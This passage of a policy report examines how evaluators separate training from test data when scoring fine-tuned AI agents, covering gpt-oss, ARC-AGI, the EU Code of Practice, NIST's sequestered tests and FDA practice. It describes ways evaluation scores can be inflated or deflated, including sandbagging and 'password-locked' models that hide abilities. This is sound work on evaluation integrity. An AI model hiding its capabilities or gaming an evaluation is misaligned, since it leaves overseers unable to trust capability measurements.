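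Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss had already received extensive training as an agent. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, not from a lack of security knowledge. Browsing didn't help much either, since the tuned model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Another possibility is that the model learned to solve easier challenges but couldn't apply what it learned to harder ones. The researchers could have tested this by holding back some of the easier challenges from training. They rightly left out the tuned model's scores on the high-school and college sets, because it had trained on them.

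The margins of error are also narrower than they should be. The paper labels them 95% intervals but calculates them from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. The calculation resamples the agent's attempts at each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so it leaves out the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other professional challenges.

The simulated networks are a better test of work in a new environment, but scores of zero before and after training can't show whether anything transferred. There were also only five networks, so an agent that could solve 45% of such networks would still fail all five about one time in 20.

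The loose split did little harm to OpenAI's conclusion, because leaked or familiar tasks would have raised the tuned model's score, and the model still fell short of o3. Under-elicitation was the greater risk, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and their scaffold simple. The loose split would have mattered much more if the tuned model had scored high and OpenAI had presented the score as evidence of general hacking ability.

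Training and test data are less clearly separated in the biology tests. The training data included material made with Gryphon Scientific, which also helped create two of the test sets. It also included practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a skill that two other test sets measure. Wallace and colleagues don't describe any search for overlap between the training and test data. However, one of the tests, TroubleshootingBench, was new. Experts based it on 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that can't be found online.

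OpenAI did no special fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the risk area closest to METR's autonomy tests. Wallace and colleagues argue that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on many software engineering and research tasks, so little ability was likely to remain hidden. This earlier training makes under-elicitation less likely but overlap with the tests more likely. The tests included SWE-bench Verified, and the paper doesn't explain how OpenAI kept the earlier training tasks separate from it.

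### The o3 model that had practised on ARC puzzles

The non-profit foundation ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each task in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. These are single puzzles, not agent tasks, but they provide a well-documented case in which a leading company's model was trained on a benchmark's public tasks and then tested on its hidden ones.

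In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but sends to companies' models for testing. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set (about 300 puzzles), which was allowed. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders don't know how it used the puzzles or whether it added similar ones. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had contributed.

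The preview scored 82.8% on 400 public evaluation tasks, 7 points higher than on the semi-private ones. The difference could be due to chance, or the public tasks could be easier. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) warns that the evaluation sets may not be equally hard.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks. The lack of ARC training may not explain the whole drop, because the released o3 was also a different model, tuned for use in products and run with less computing power. At the medium setting, it also returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Isolating the effect of ARC training would require comparing otherwise identical models with and without it.

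### When hidden tests resemble public tasks

ARC Prize originally expected hidden tasks to prevent overfitting, because each puzzle follows its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that this protection has weakened. In a test of Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. They take this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They can't say how much the data raised the score, or whether Google included it deliberately.

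*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a model can overfit to hidden tasks it has never seen. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the ideas in the hidden test. A search of the training data for copies of the hidden tasks would find none, because the developer never had them.

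Developers can also fit scaffolds to the public tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) clearly discloses that the developers of its puzzle-solving system used 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, and made their final adjustments on the public evaluation tasks. The system scored 76.1% on the public evaluation tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, which the paper treats as a sign of limited overfitting. However, with about 120 tasks in each set, the margin of error on this 3.2-point difference is about 11 points.

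The paper also reports 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks and calls this a fully blind test, with no exposure to ARC-AGI-1 tasks during design. That description is doubtful, because Chollet and colleagues report that ARC-AGI-2's public training set includes 400 tasks from ARC-AGI-1. The developers had probably worked with other ARC-AGI-1 tasks, even if they never saw the hidden ones.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, tests agents in small games with no instructions. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. Its designers tried to make the hidden games different in kind from the public ones. The hidden games are harder and use a wider range of mechanics, with limited overlap with the public set. ARC Prize never reports public scores on its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

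The designers also checked whether two games were different enough by asking whether one program could solve both with at most half as much code as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game takes 200 lines of code to solve and a single 200-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. Evaluators could similarly group tasks into families by how much code their solutions share, but they would first need comparable solution programs for the tasks.

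To test whether scaffolds carry over to new games, ARC Prize hired researchers to build them for three public games, then tried them on the full public set. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. ARC Prize concludes that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game is among the three that ARC Prize names as targets, so the example is better evidence of uneven transfer than of no transfer.

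By July 2026, coding agents had come close to the maximum score on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports these results and limits its claim to the 25 games it used. Two of the models were released after the games became public and may have been trained on material about them. The researchers removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

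ARC Prize intends its official leaderboard to show how well a model performs without special preparation, so it tries to exclude systems trained on similar games. METR, by contrast, wants to know what a model could do after plausible further training, which may include practice on similar tasks. An evaluator with METR's aim could still use a hidden test like ARC Prize's, fine-tuning the model on public environments and scoring it on private ones with different mechanics.

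### What government institutes and developers disclose

Government institutes have published advice on separating data, but little about how they do it in particular tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for handling differences between training and test data properly and avoiding leaks. It doesn't specify whether the sets should differ by item, family or environment. The techniques it lists include prompts, tools and scaffolds, but not fine-tuning.

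NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, gives more specific advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends looking closely at two to five items first, using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The sets must not share any items, and evaluators should not look at the final set while making adjustments. NAAIMES calls the failure to use separate data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

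These proportions are only a rule of thumb, and they would leave a small agent benchmark with very few scored tasks. In a test of 120 tasks, the final set would have 24 to 36 tasks. At a success rate of 35%, the margin of error would be 16 to 19 points, even if none of the tasks were related. NAAIMES also excludes agent evaluations from the document's scope, though it says many of the practices apply to them.

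Developers' reports are often less specific. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all read "Not Mentioned". Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their use of tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts, and Anthropic also used versions of its model without the usual refusals in some tests. OpenAI reported custom training for GPT-5 where relevant, but its system card didn't specify which tests used it. Readers can't tell whether the scores on autonomy tasks came from a specially trained model or, if they did, which tasks it was trained on.

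## What current rules and official test programmes require

Companies have so far mostly decided for themselves what to disclose about fine-tuning before a test, but official documents now call for more. Of these, the EU's Code of Practice and the best-practice document from the international network NAAIMES deal most directly with separating training data from test data. Neither requires the scored tasks to come from different task families or environments than the training tasks.

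### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess them for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission issued in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that don't sign it must prove compliance another way. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. The EU's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from SCL, a British technology-law society.

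The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers fine-tuned agents. It counts variants with different fine-tuning or tools as versions of the same model. It lists the ability to operate autonomously as a source of risk, and loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

Signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimises under-elicitation and sandbagging, and matches what relevant misusers could do. Examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning and better prompts, scaffolds and tools. A developer doesn't have to fine-tune for every test, but if those misusers could fine-tune the model, the developer must match what they could achieve. These standards apply to the full assessment before release, and quick checks during development are exempt.

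The Code is less direct about keeping test data out of training. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. The glossary lists ways to show this, including large samples, inspection of trajectories, and "using train-test splits and respecting canary strings". These are examples, and the Code does not specify whether to split by item or by task family, so a split by item fits the wording. In the earlier 120-task example, a developer could report the 60% score on practised families and cite its split as evidence of internal validity, without ever measuring the 35% score on new families.

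The AI Office could argue for a stricter reading, because the Code also requires external validity, meaning that a result must be a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. A score on task families the model has practised is a poor proxy for its work in general. Evaluations must also be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, and experiments such as those by Xi and colleagues have shown how little of a gain may carry over to new environments. But the developer could reasonably reply that the Code allows it to show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world and how varied the test is. A sentence admitting that every scored task came from a practised family might therefore be enough. The AI Office could then ask for a score on families the model had not practised.

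Under one provision of the Code, an inflated score for one model could lead to less scrutiny of another. A developer can skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Suppose the reference model scored 60% after training on the benchmark's task families, and would have scored 35% without that training. A new model that scores 50% without such training meets this condition, although it is probably the more capable of the two. The Code also has other conditions and requires a safety margin for measurement error, but these would expose the problem only if someone knew how the reference model had been trained.

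### Access to training data and test runs

External evaluators normally take part in the assessment before release, unless the exemption applies or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They must not depend on the developer financially or answer to its managers. Under the Code, their access differs before and after release, and the AI Office receives a report.

| Who | What they receive | What the developer may do with their test data |
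|---|---|---|
| External evaluators before release | Relevant training data, test sets, past results and raw model outputs, where appropriate | Store or analyse test inputs and outputs only with the evaluators' permission |
| External evaluators after release | The most capable released version and the one with the fewest safeguards, with their reasoning where available | Use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and train on test inputs or outputs only with permission |
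| AI Office | A high-level description of the training data, an account of the elicitation, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | No such limit applies |

With the training data and the test tasks, an external evaluator could run the full search for overlap described earlier. Raw outputs would also allow tests based on token probabilities, although those often fail after reinforcement learning. The weak point is the phrase "as appropriate", since a developer may argue that a particular evaluator doesn't need the training data. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is longer than the roughly ten days METR had with o1-preview but would still leave little time to search the data, fine-tune the model and run a new test.

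The limit on storing test data matters especially for agent tests. When an evaluator accesses a model through the developer's servers, every instruction, file and tool response passes through them. A developer that kept the logs would have most of the test, along with successful runs that could serve as training data. However, the limit refers only to test runs, and the Code doesn't mention the training tasks an evaluator must upload to fine-tune the model on the same servers. Those tasks could reveal which kinds of work the final test will cover.

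The AI Office's five samples are a weak check for leaks. If 10% of a test's tasks had leaked into the training data, five random runs would include at least one leaked task only 41% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 29 runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but these are also test runs, and a reader who can't compare them with the training data may mistake a run on a leaked task for skilled work. A later investigation might learn more, because signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release.

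### Guidance from NIST and the international network

In the United States, the official guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and AI agent systems. The announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

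According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft's principles for designing a test include comparability between models and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. The two can conflict because fine-tuning each model separately can distort the comparison. NAAIMES deals with a similar conflict over prompts. It requires the same scoring for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

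The draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. If evaluators published task-level results and disclosed which task families the model had practised, outsiders could calculate separate scores for practised and new families.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to recommend repeated runs and deliberate changes to instructions, environments and infrastructure. In their tests, agents often coped with genuine faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when an instruction was phrased differently. The researchers propose these changes to measure reliability, but an auditor could also use them as altered tests of the kind described earlier.

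The best-practice document from NAAIMES is more specific about separation. Besides requiring separate sets for tuning and final scoring, as described earlier, it asks evaluators to record how and why they allocated the items, record the settings they tried and discarded, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. An auditor could use these records to check whether anyone ran the final set too early. The document still recommends splitting by item, although it warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data, which means that overlap can extend beyond shared items.

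It also doesn't cover fine-tuned agents. It describes elicitation through changes to prompts and settings, and leaves agent tests to other documents, including NIST's draft and METR's protocol. METR's protocol doesn't specify a level of split either. In Seoul in July, members of the network discussed open questions about evaluating agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

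Other American measures are newer or narrower. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. NIST asked for comments on another draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use AI, so it differs from an autonomy score. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will have to check how a company separated its training tasks from its tests.

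### Test sets that developers never see

A sequestered test set is one that an independent body holds and developers never see. It protects the test tasks without relying on developers to follow rules about splits or storage. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes the arrangement in its road map:

1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it.
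2. A developer submits a model.
3. NIST tests the model on the hidden data in a sequestered environment.
4. NIST publishes the model's name, its score and a measure of uncertainty.

Sending the model to the data avoids the weakness in ARC Prize's semi-private tests, where ARC Prize has to send the tasks to companies' models. The data provider still knows the test items, so keeping them secret depends on the provider as well as on NIST. This protection covers only the items themselves, so a developer could still train on very similar data, as is also possible with ARC's hidden puzzles.

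AITE doesn't yet test agents. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, each with 641 to 10,000 trials. The model must interpret measurements from quantum devices, check images of genetic variants, or recognise public safety events in video frames. In each test, it receives text and images and replies with text. The video test uses one fixed prompt and a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for elicitation during the test. The frames come from scripted videos dating from April 2026, so models frozen before then can't have trained on them.

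NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect results on the current tasks to resemble results on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many datasets. It plans to have hundreds of tests, with no fixed dates. Agent tests would be harder to host, since NIST would have to run websites, repositories or terminals alongside the model, sometimes for hours. It would also need a copy of the model. AITE protects submitted models as controlled unclassified information, but the companies with the strongest models may still not want to hand them over.

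Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists only one model, an unnamed example, which had an average error rate of 0.56 on the genetics test (95% interval 0.55 to 0.57). The measure averages the rates of two kinds of error, so answering at random, or giving the same answer every time, would produce 0.50. The model was therefore reliably worse than guessing. It may have misread the images, or the prompt or the labels may be wrong. Because the test is sequestered, only the body that holds the data, or an auditor it admits, can inspect the items to find out. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro through this kind of inspection.

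### How American regulators handle test data for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Its 2012 guidance on computer-aided detection covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. A manufacturer trains the software on some scans and tests it on others for which the diagnosis is known. Such scans are expensive to collect, and manufacturers want to test each new version, so the FDA accepts that they may reuse test data. To limit overfitting, the guidance suggests several controls:

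- Draw each test sample at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
- Set a small limit on how often any one case can appear in a test.
- Retire scans made with outdated equipment or methods.
- Keep the collection behind a firewall, so that the software's developers see only summary results.
- Log each use of the data, including who had access, the test conditions and the results.

If a manufacturer has 1,200 scans, draws 300 for each test and uses no scan more than three times, it can run at most 12 tests before it needs new scans. A regulator can check the log to see whether the manufacturer kept to the limit.

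In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts adopted the principle that developers should consider every likely source of dependence between the training and test sets, including patients, the way the data was acquired, and the site. Each of these has a rough equivalent in agent tests.

| Shared by training and test scans | What the software may learn instead of the disease | Counterpart in an agent test |
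|---|---|---|
| Patient | One person's anatomy | Task family |
| Scanner or settings | The look of the machine's images | Tools |
| Hospital | Local habits and types of patient | Environment |

This principle requires more than using different scans for training and testing. Putting one scan of a patient in the training set and another scan of the same patient in the test set would make the result look too good. The EU Code has no comparable list.

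The comparison with agents is closest for the controls on reuse. A firewall, a limit on uses and an access log would work in much the same way for a collection of agent tasks, but the limit would have to apply to task families as well as single tasks, because a developer can learn about a family from any of its members. Separating the data is harder for agents because evaluators have to decide where one task family ends and another begins, whereas patients are easy to count and keep apart. Regulators can also use medical software's stated purpose, such as finding lung nodules on adults' scans, to decide which patients and hospitals the test should represent, but no comparable statement covers everything an autonomous agent might do.

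The FDA also has more leverage than the AI Office. Its guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer generally has to satisfy the agency before it can sell this kind of software. Signatories of the EU Code send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, but they don't have to wait for its approval. The incentives also differ, because a manufacturer wants a high score, while an AI developer facing expensive safeguards may prefer a low autonomy score. The FDA's controls are there to stop manufacturers from inflating scores, but a locked test set can't prevent a developer from lowering its score by eliciting the model badly.

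## Separation standards a regulator could adopt, compared

A regulator who wanted a stricter rule than the EU Code's would have to specify how different the scored tasks must be from those the model practised. Evaluators already use parts of five standards that could go into such a rule:

- The developer removes duplicates of test tasks from the fine-tuning data and signs a statement saying so.
- The evaluator splits the tasks by family.
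- The evaluator splits them by environment and tools.
- An independent body keeps the test sequestered until the developer has frozen the fine-tuned model.
- The evaluator reports a near score, from new tasks in practised families, beside a far score, from environments the model has never practised in.

No regulator or study appears to have compared all five standards. The comparison, the judgements about how developers could game each standard, and the filing at the end are this report's own analysis. The margins in the table assume 60 scored tasks, a 35% success rate and, as before, an invented correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same family or environment.

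| Standard | Claim the score supports | Who must hold what | Cost in tasks and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates removed | The model solved tasks it had not practised in nearly the same form | One party needs both the fine-tuning data and the test | Few test tasks; 12 points either way |
| Family split | It can do new kinds of task in familiar software | The evaluator holds the grouping rule and test families; the developer lists every training task | Whole families lost to training; 30 points with six test families |
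| Environment and tool split | It can work in unfamiliar software | The evaluator holds the new environments; the developer lists all those used in any stage of fine-tuning | New software to build; 45 points with four environments |
| Sequestered test | It did not memorise these tasks | An independent body holds the test and a hash of the frozen model | Fresh tasks for later rounds; precision depends on the number of families |
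| Near and far scores | How far its ability depends on what it practised | The evaluator holds both tests; the developer lists training tasks and environments | Two tests, each with its own margin |

### Removing duplicates and signing a statement

A developer can sign the statement honestly and still be wrong, because the best standard filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5% of known semantic duplicates. A check can also label a training set "clean" under generous limits. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes an automatic check that returns "clean" when the exact-match rate for a benchmark is below 5% and the near-duplicate rate is below 10%. If a regulator applied those limits to the share of test tasks duplicated in the training set, a developer could train on near-duplicates of five tasks from a 60-task test, two of them exact copies,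 and still pass, and those five tasks could add 8 points to the score.

The statement would be more useful if it named the search method, the parts of each trajectory searched, and the share of planted duplicates the search found. The search also requires access to both sets of data, so a developer running it would need the test tasks, which would end their secrecy, and an evaluator would need the training data. They could exchange hashes of word sequences instead, but these would reveal only verbatim overlap.

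### Where one family or environment ends

A family split is only as good as its rule for grouping tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, separates families by content and solution structure, so a task with a changed name or constant stays in the same family. It used eight development families to try out the software and tuned no prompt or budget on the scored families. It also scored only one task per family, which avoids correlation within families but lets one faulty task spoil the result for a whole family.

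A developer who chose the grouping could count two similar templates as separate families, train on one and test on the other. A benchmark's official held-out label doesn't rule out such overlap. Ferraz and colleagues note that SciWorld's held-out set, like ALFWorld's, stays within the task groups used for training. *EnvHarness* (2026), a paper on reshaping training environments, trains on 20 WebArena tasks from each sub-domain and tests on the rest. For SWE-bench, it trains on 100 tasks from one subset and tests on 407 from another. These splits are ordinary in research, but a regulator applying a family or environment standard would have to reject them.

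*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows how much a family split can change a result. Its controllers, which decide when an agent should act and when it should step back, had a stable advantage on the 82 task families used in development but none on 89 new ones. The error bars for the 82 families came from 120 reshuffles of the same pool, so they measured how much the result depended on which of those families the paper reported, not how the controllers would do on new ones. A developer could easily make the same mistake in a filing by putting a small error bar on a near score and presenting it as a measure of general autonomy.

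With an environment split, it also matters who builds the test environment. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested three agents on the same eight tasks in a simulated company. The pass rate was 68.0% when the company's materials existed before the tasks and 76.7% when experts selected materials to suit the tasks, because the agents then found the evidence more often. Switching from one expert's version of an environment to another's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points. A developer who builds the test environment could therefore gain several points without leaking anything. Using an outside builder removes that opportunity, and adding a second builder would show how much the score depends on the first one's choices.

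### Keeping the test closed until the model is frozen

Opening an older task after the freeze is less safe than writing a new one, because someone who wrote it or an earlier test-taker may have leaked it. Either way, the evaluator needs to know that the developer didn't change the model after the test was opened. If the developer hands over a hash of the weights at the freeze, an evaluator who has the weights can use it to detect any change. An evaluator who can reach the model only through the developer's servers can't easily check the hash, and those servers may log the test tasks.

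*Signed RL Environments* (2026) offers a way to trace such leaks. It has 21 agent tasks, of which three are public and 18 are held back. Every copy of a task contains a canary string, and each laboratory can be given its own, so that a string found in training data would show whose copy had leaked. A developer could still remove the string, or train on imitations of the hidden tasks, as ARC Prize found with its puzzles.

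Sequestered tests also need regular replacement. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are refreshed continuously or drawn at random from a growing pool. Secrecy makes faulty tasks harder to spot, but NIST suggests evaluators can share data on a representative subset of them while keeping the rest hidden.

### Reporting a near and a far score

Paired reporting still requires the evaluator to remove duplicates from the near test, draw a clear boundary around the far test, and keep both closed until the freeze. It shows the evaluator how narrow the gains from fine-tuning are. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) built such a pair to test guards, which are programs that check whether an agent's actions comply with a policy. The near test has 1,070 episodes from 187 scenarios, in groups that the training data also covers. The far test has only 304 episodes from 67 scenarios, in new groups.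 The developers removed semantic duplicates across the splits and never used test results to adjust the guards.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained on 1,500 tasks and tested on 300 variants from the same families and 200 tasks from excluded families. All the tasks used the same terminal and tool system, so the 200 tasks test performance on new families but not in new environments. The developers also used 206 of the 500 test tasks to evaluate checkpoints and compare design choices. A regulator would want the final score to come from the other 294, or from new tasks.

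Small benchmarks may have too few tasks to divide. *VeRO* (2026), which studies agents that improve other agents, had 137 usable tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Three sets of about 40, 47 and 50 tasks would have let individual tasks dominate the scores, so it used two sets. For the GPQA benchmark, it used no development set and accepted the risk of overfitting.

The untuned model's scores may not show whether the near and far tests are equally hard, because its original training may have favoured one of them. Human baselines are another way to check this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends collecting them from experts in the field and recording how long the experts take.

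### One dangerous task or broad autonomy

The model in the earlier 120-task example scored 60% on task families it had practised and 35% on new ones. Those who favour the higher figure argue that a misuser would ignore the evaluator's split and train the model on the very job they wanted done, so a test that excludes that kind of job understates the risk. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Their attacker could collect data on the harmful task but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. METR (2024) also counts fine-tuning as a threat when a developer might release the model's weights, a thief might steal them, or the developer's own staff might modify the model.

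The other side argues that a score on task families the model has practised mainly measures how well it was taught those tasks. The small transfer that Xi and colleagues measured supports this view, as does Kapoor and colleagues' rule that broader claims need less familiar tests. A regulation based on scores from practised families could impose the same safeguards on a model that learned one narrow routine as on one that can work independently in many settings.

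Spiesberger and colleagues accept as valid the objection to strict separation that developers may not need models that handle unfamiliar tasks if they can train on all the common ones. They still want developers to state openly that they are departing from the usual separation of training and test data. They add that even perfect skill at filling the gaps between practised tasks may not, in practice, be the same as skill at new ones.

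Which score a rule should use depends on what its threshold is for. If the regulator is worried about one dangerous task, such as breaking into a particular type of network, the near score is the better measure, provided that the fine-tuning matches what the attacker it has in mind would have the resources to do. The individual test tasks must still be new, because an attacker can practise on copies of a network but usually has to succeed against one that differs from them.

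If the threshold concerns broad autonomy, the far score is the better measure, because nobody can train a model on every job it might encounter while running unsupervised for weeks. A high near score shows that the model can learn particular jobs, but not what it would do when the work changes.

Many harmful projects fall between these cases. Suppose a project requires three jobs in a row, and the model independently has a 60% chance of succeeding at each job it was trained on and a 35% chance at each job it wasn't. If the misuser trained the model on all three, it would finish the project 22% of the time (0.6³). If they could train it on only one, it would finish about 7% of the time (0.6 × 0.35 × 0.35). A regulator concerned about such projects needs both scores and a judgement about which jobs a misuser could train the model on.

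### What developers gain from a low or a high score

A developer may want a low score in its safety filing, if scoring above a threshold would require expensive safeguards, and a high score in its launch announcement to promote the product.

| Standard | How to lower the score | How to raise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates removed | Call solved tasks duplicates | Use a weak search | Evidence for exclusions; planted duplicates |
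| Family split | Train on families that don't help | Divide one family into several | An outside party sets the groups before training |
| Environment and tool split | Train in an ill-matched environment | Choose a new environment that works like the old one | Take the higher of the tuned and untuned scores; use an outside builder |
| Sequestered test | Submit a weakly tuned model | Practise on imitations | The evaluator does the tuning; new families in each round |
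| Near and far scores | Tune weakly, so that both stay low | Advertise only the near score | Check the near gain; publish both |

Deliberately weak fine-tuning is hard to prove because honest teams also get poor results. One baseline in *EnvOpt* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's Codex tool, to keep revising the training environments. On held-out tests, the resulting models averaged 1.7 points below the untrained model at the smallest of three sizes and 7.0 points below it at a larger one. Choices that seem technical can also affect results. Liu and colleagues found that letting a model reason step by step during reinforcement learning was crucial for preserving its performance in other environments. A developer could omit this reasoning and say it was to save money.

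Taking the higher of the tuned and untuned scores prevents fine-tuning from lowering the result below the untuned score. METR similarly tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of a model or agent. This biases the result slightly upward. If two versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the higher score will on average exceed the true rate by 0.56 standard errors, or about 3.5 points on 60 independent tasks. Two versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so the actual excess would usually be smaller.

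This remedy does not address tuning that helps a little when it could have helped a lot. The near score is a partial check, since competent training on a task family should usually raise the score on new tasks from that family. If it doesn't, the developer should explain why. There can be a good reason; gpt-oss, for example, had already been trained extensively as an agent. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and suggests that another team later test that claim by trying to do so.

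METR proposes testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide its abilities unless given a password. If the evaluator's fine-tuning fails to recover the hidden abilities, a low score from the same procedure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

A developer can also lower its model's score by claiming that tasks the model solved were contaminated. Suppose a model solves 33 of 60 tasks, or 55%, and the threshold is 50%. If the developer persuades the evaluator to discard seven of the solved tasks, the score falls to 26 out of 53, or 49%. Replacing those seven with new tasks would only partly correct this. If the model solved new tasks at the same 55% rate, it would solve about four of the seven, for a total of about 30 out of 60, or 50%.

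The evaluator should therefore apply the exclusion rule to failed tasks as well. If the rule flags failed tasks at the same rate, it removes about six of them and the score stays at 55%. If it flags mostly solved tasks, either exposure helped the model or the rule is biased, and the evidence for each exclusion should help show which. Developers shouldn't benefit from a leak they caused, so a sensible rule would keep the old score in force for safety purposes until the model has taken a replacement test.

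Developers should need strong evidence before they can call a task contaminated. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and Su (2026) distinguish exposure during training, retrieval of answers during the test, and leaks through the scaffold or test software, because each requires different evidence. They found that GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on benchmark tasks than on control tasks across 100 pairs, but called the result inconclusive because the 95% intervals included zero. A regulator should not let a developer exclude tasks on the basis of a gap like that alone.

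Proof of exposure also doesn't establish that a score is invalid. For example, an agent may have been able to read the hidden tests, but it may be unclear whether they influenced its answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) has auditors record separately which shortcut was available, what the agent did with it, and whether the score still supports the claim about the agent's ability.

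Developers who want high scores have an incentive to cheat because they gain from hidden duplicates, generous corrections of failed runs, and reporting only the best of many checkpoints. Disclosure can put honest companies at a disadvantage. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that their findings about Olmo 3 could discourage other developers from publishing their data. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring a sequestered test for claims based on training data that auditors haven't seen, while letting developers who open their data to auditors also use cheaper standards.

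### The records an auditor would need

All of these remedies depend on records that the developer or evaluator makes before anyone knows the score. An auditor would need at least:

- Data hashes. These should cover the raw training runs, the examples made from them, the reinforcement-learning environments and the frozen weights. A hash shows whether a file has changed since the developer recorded it, but not what the file contains, so the auditor also needs access to the file.
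- Task provenance. For every training and test task, this means its author or source, its date, any parent task, and any teacher model that wrote solutions for it.
- The grouping rule. The evaluator should record how it defined families and environments, the resulting groups, and the random seed used to assign them to training or test.
- A log of test accesses. This should include debugging runs, discarded runs and partial looks at the test, with the date, the person and the model version.
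- The untuned baseline. The auditor needs results for each task on both the near and far tests, with the same tools and limits as the tuned model.
- Exclusions and repairs. For each one, the evaluator should record the evidence, who made the decision, and the score before and after.

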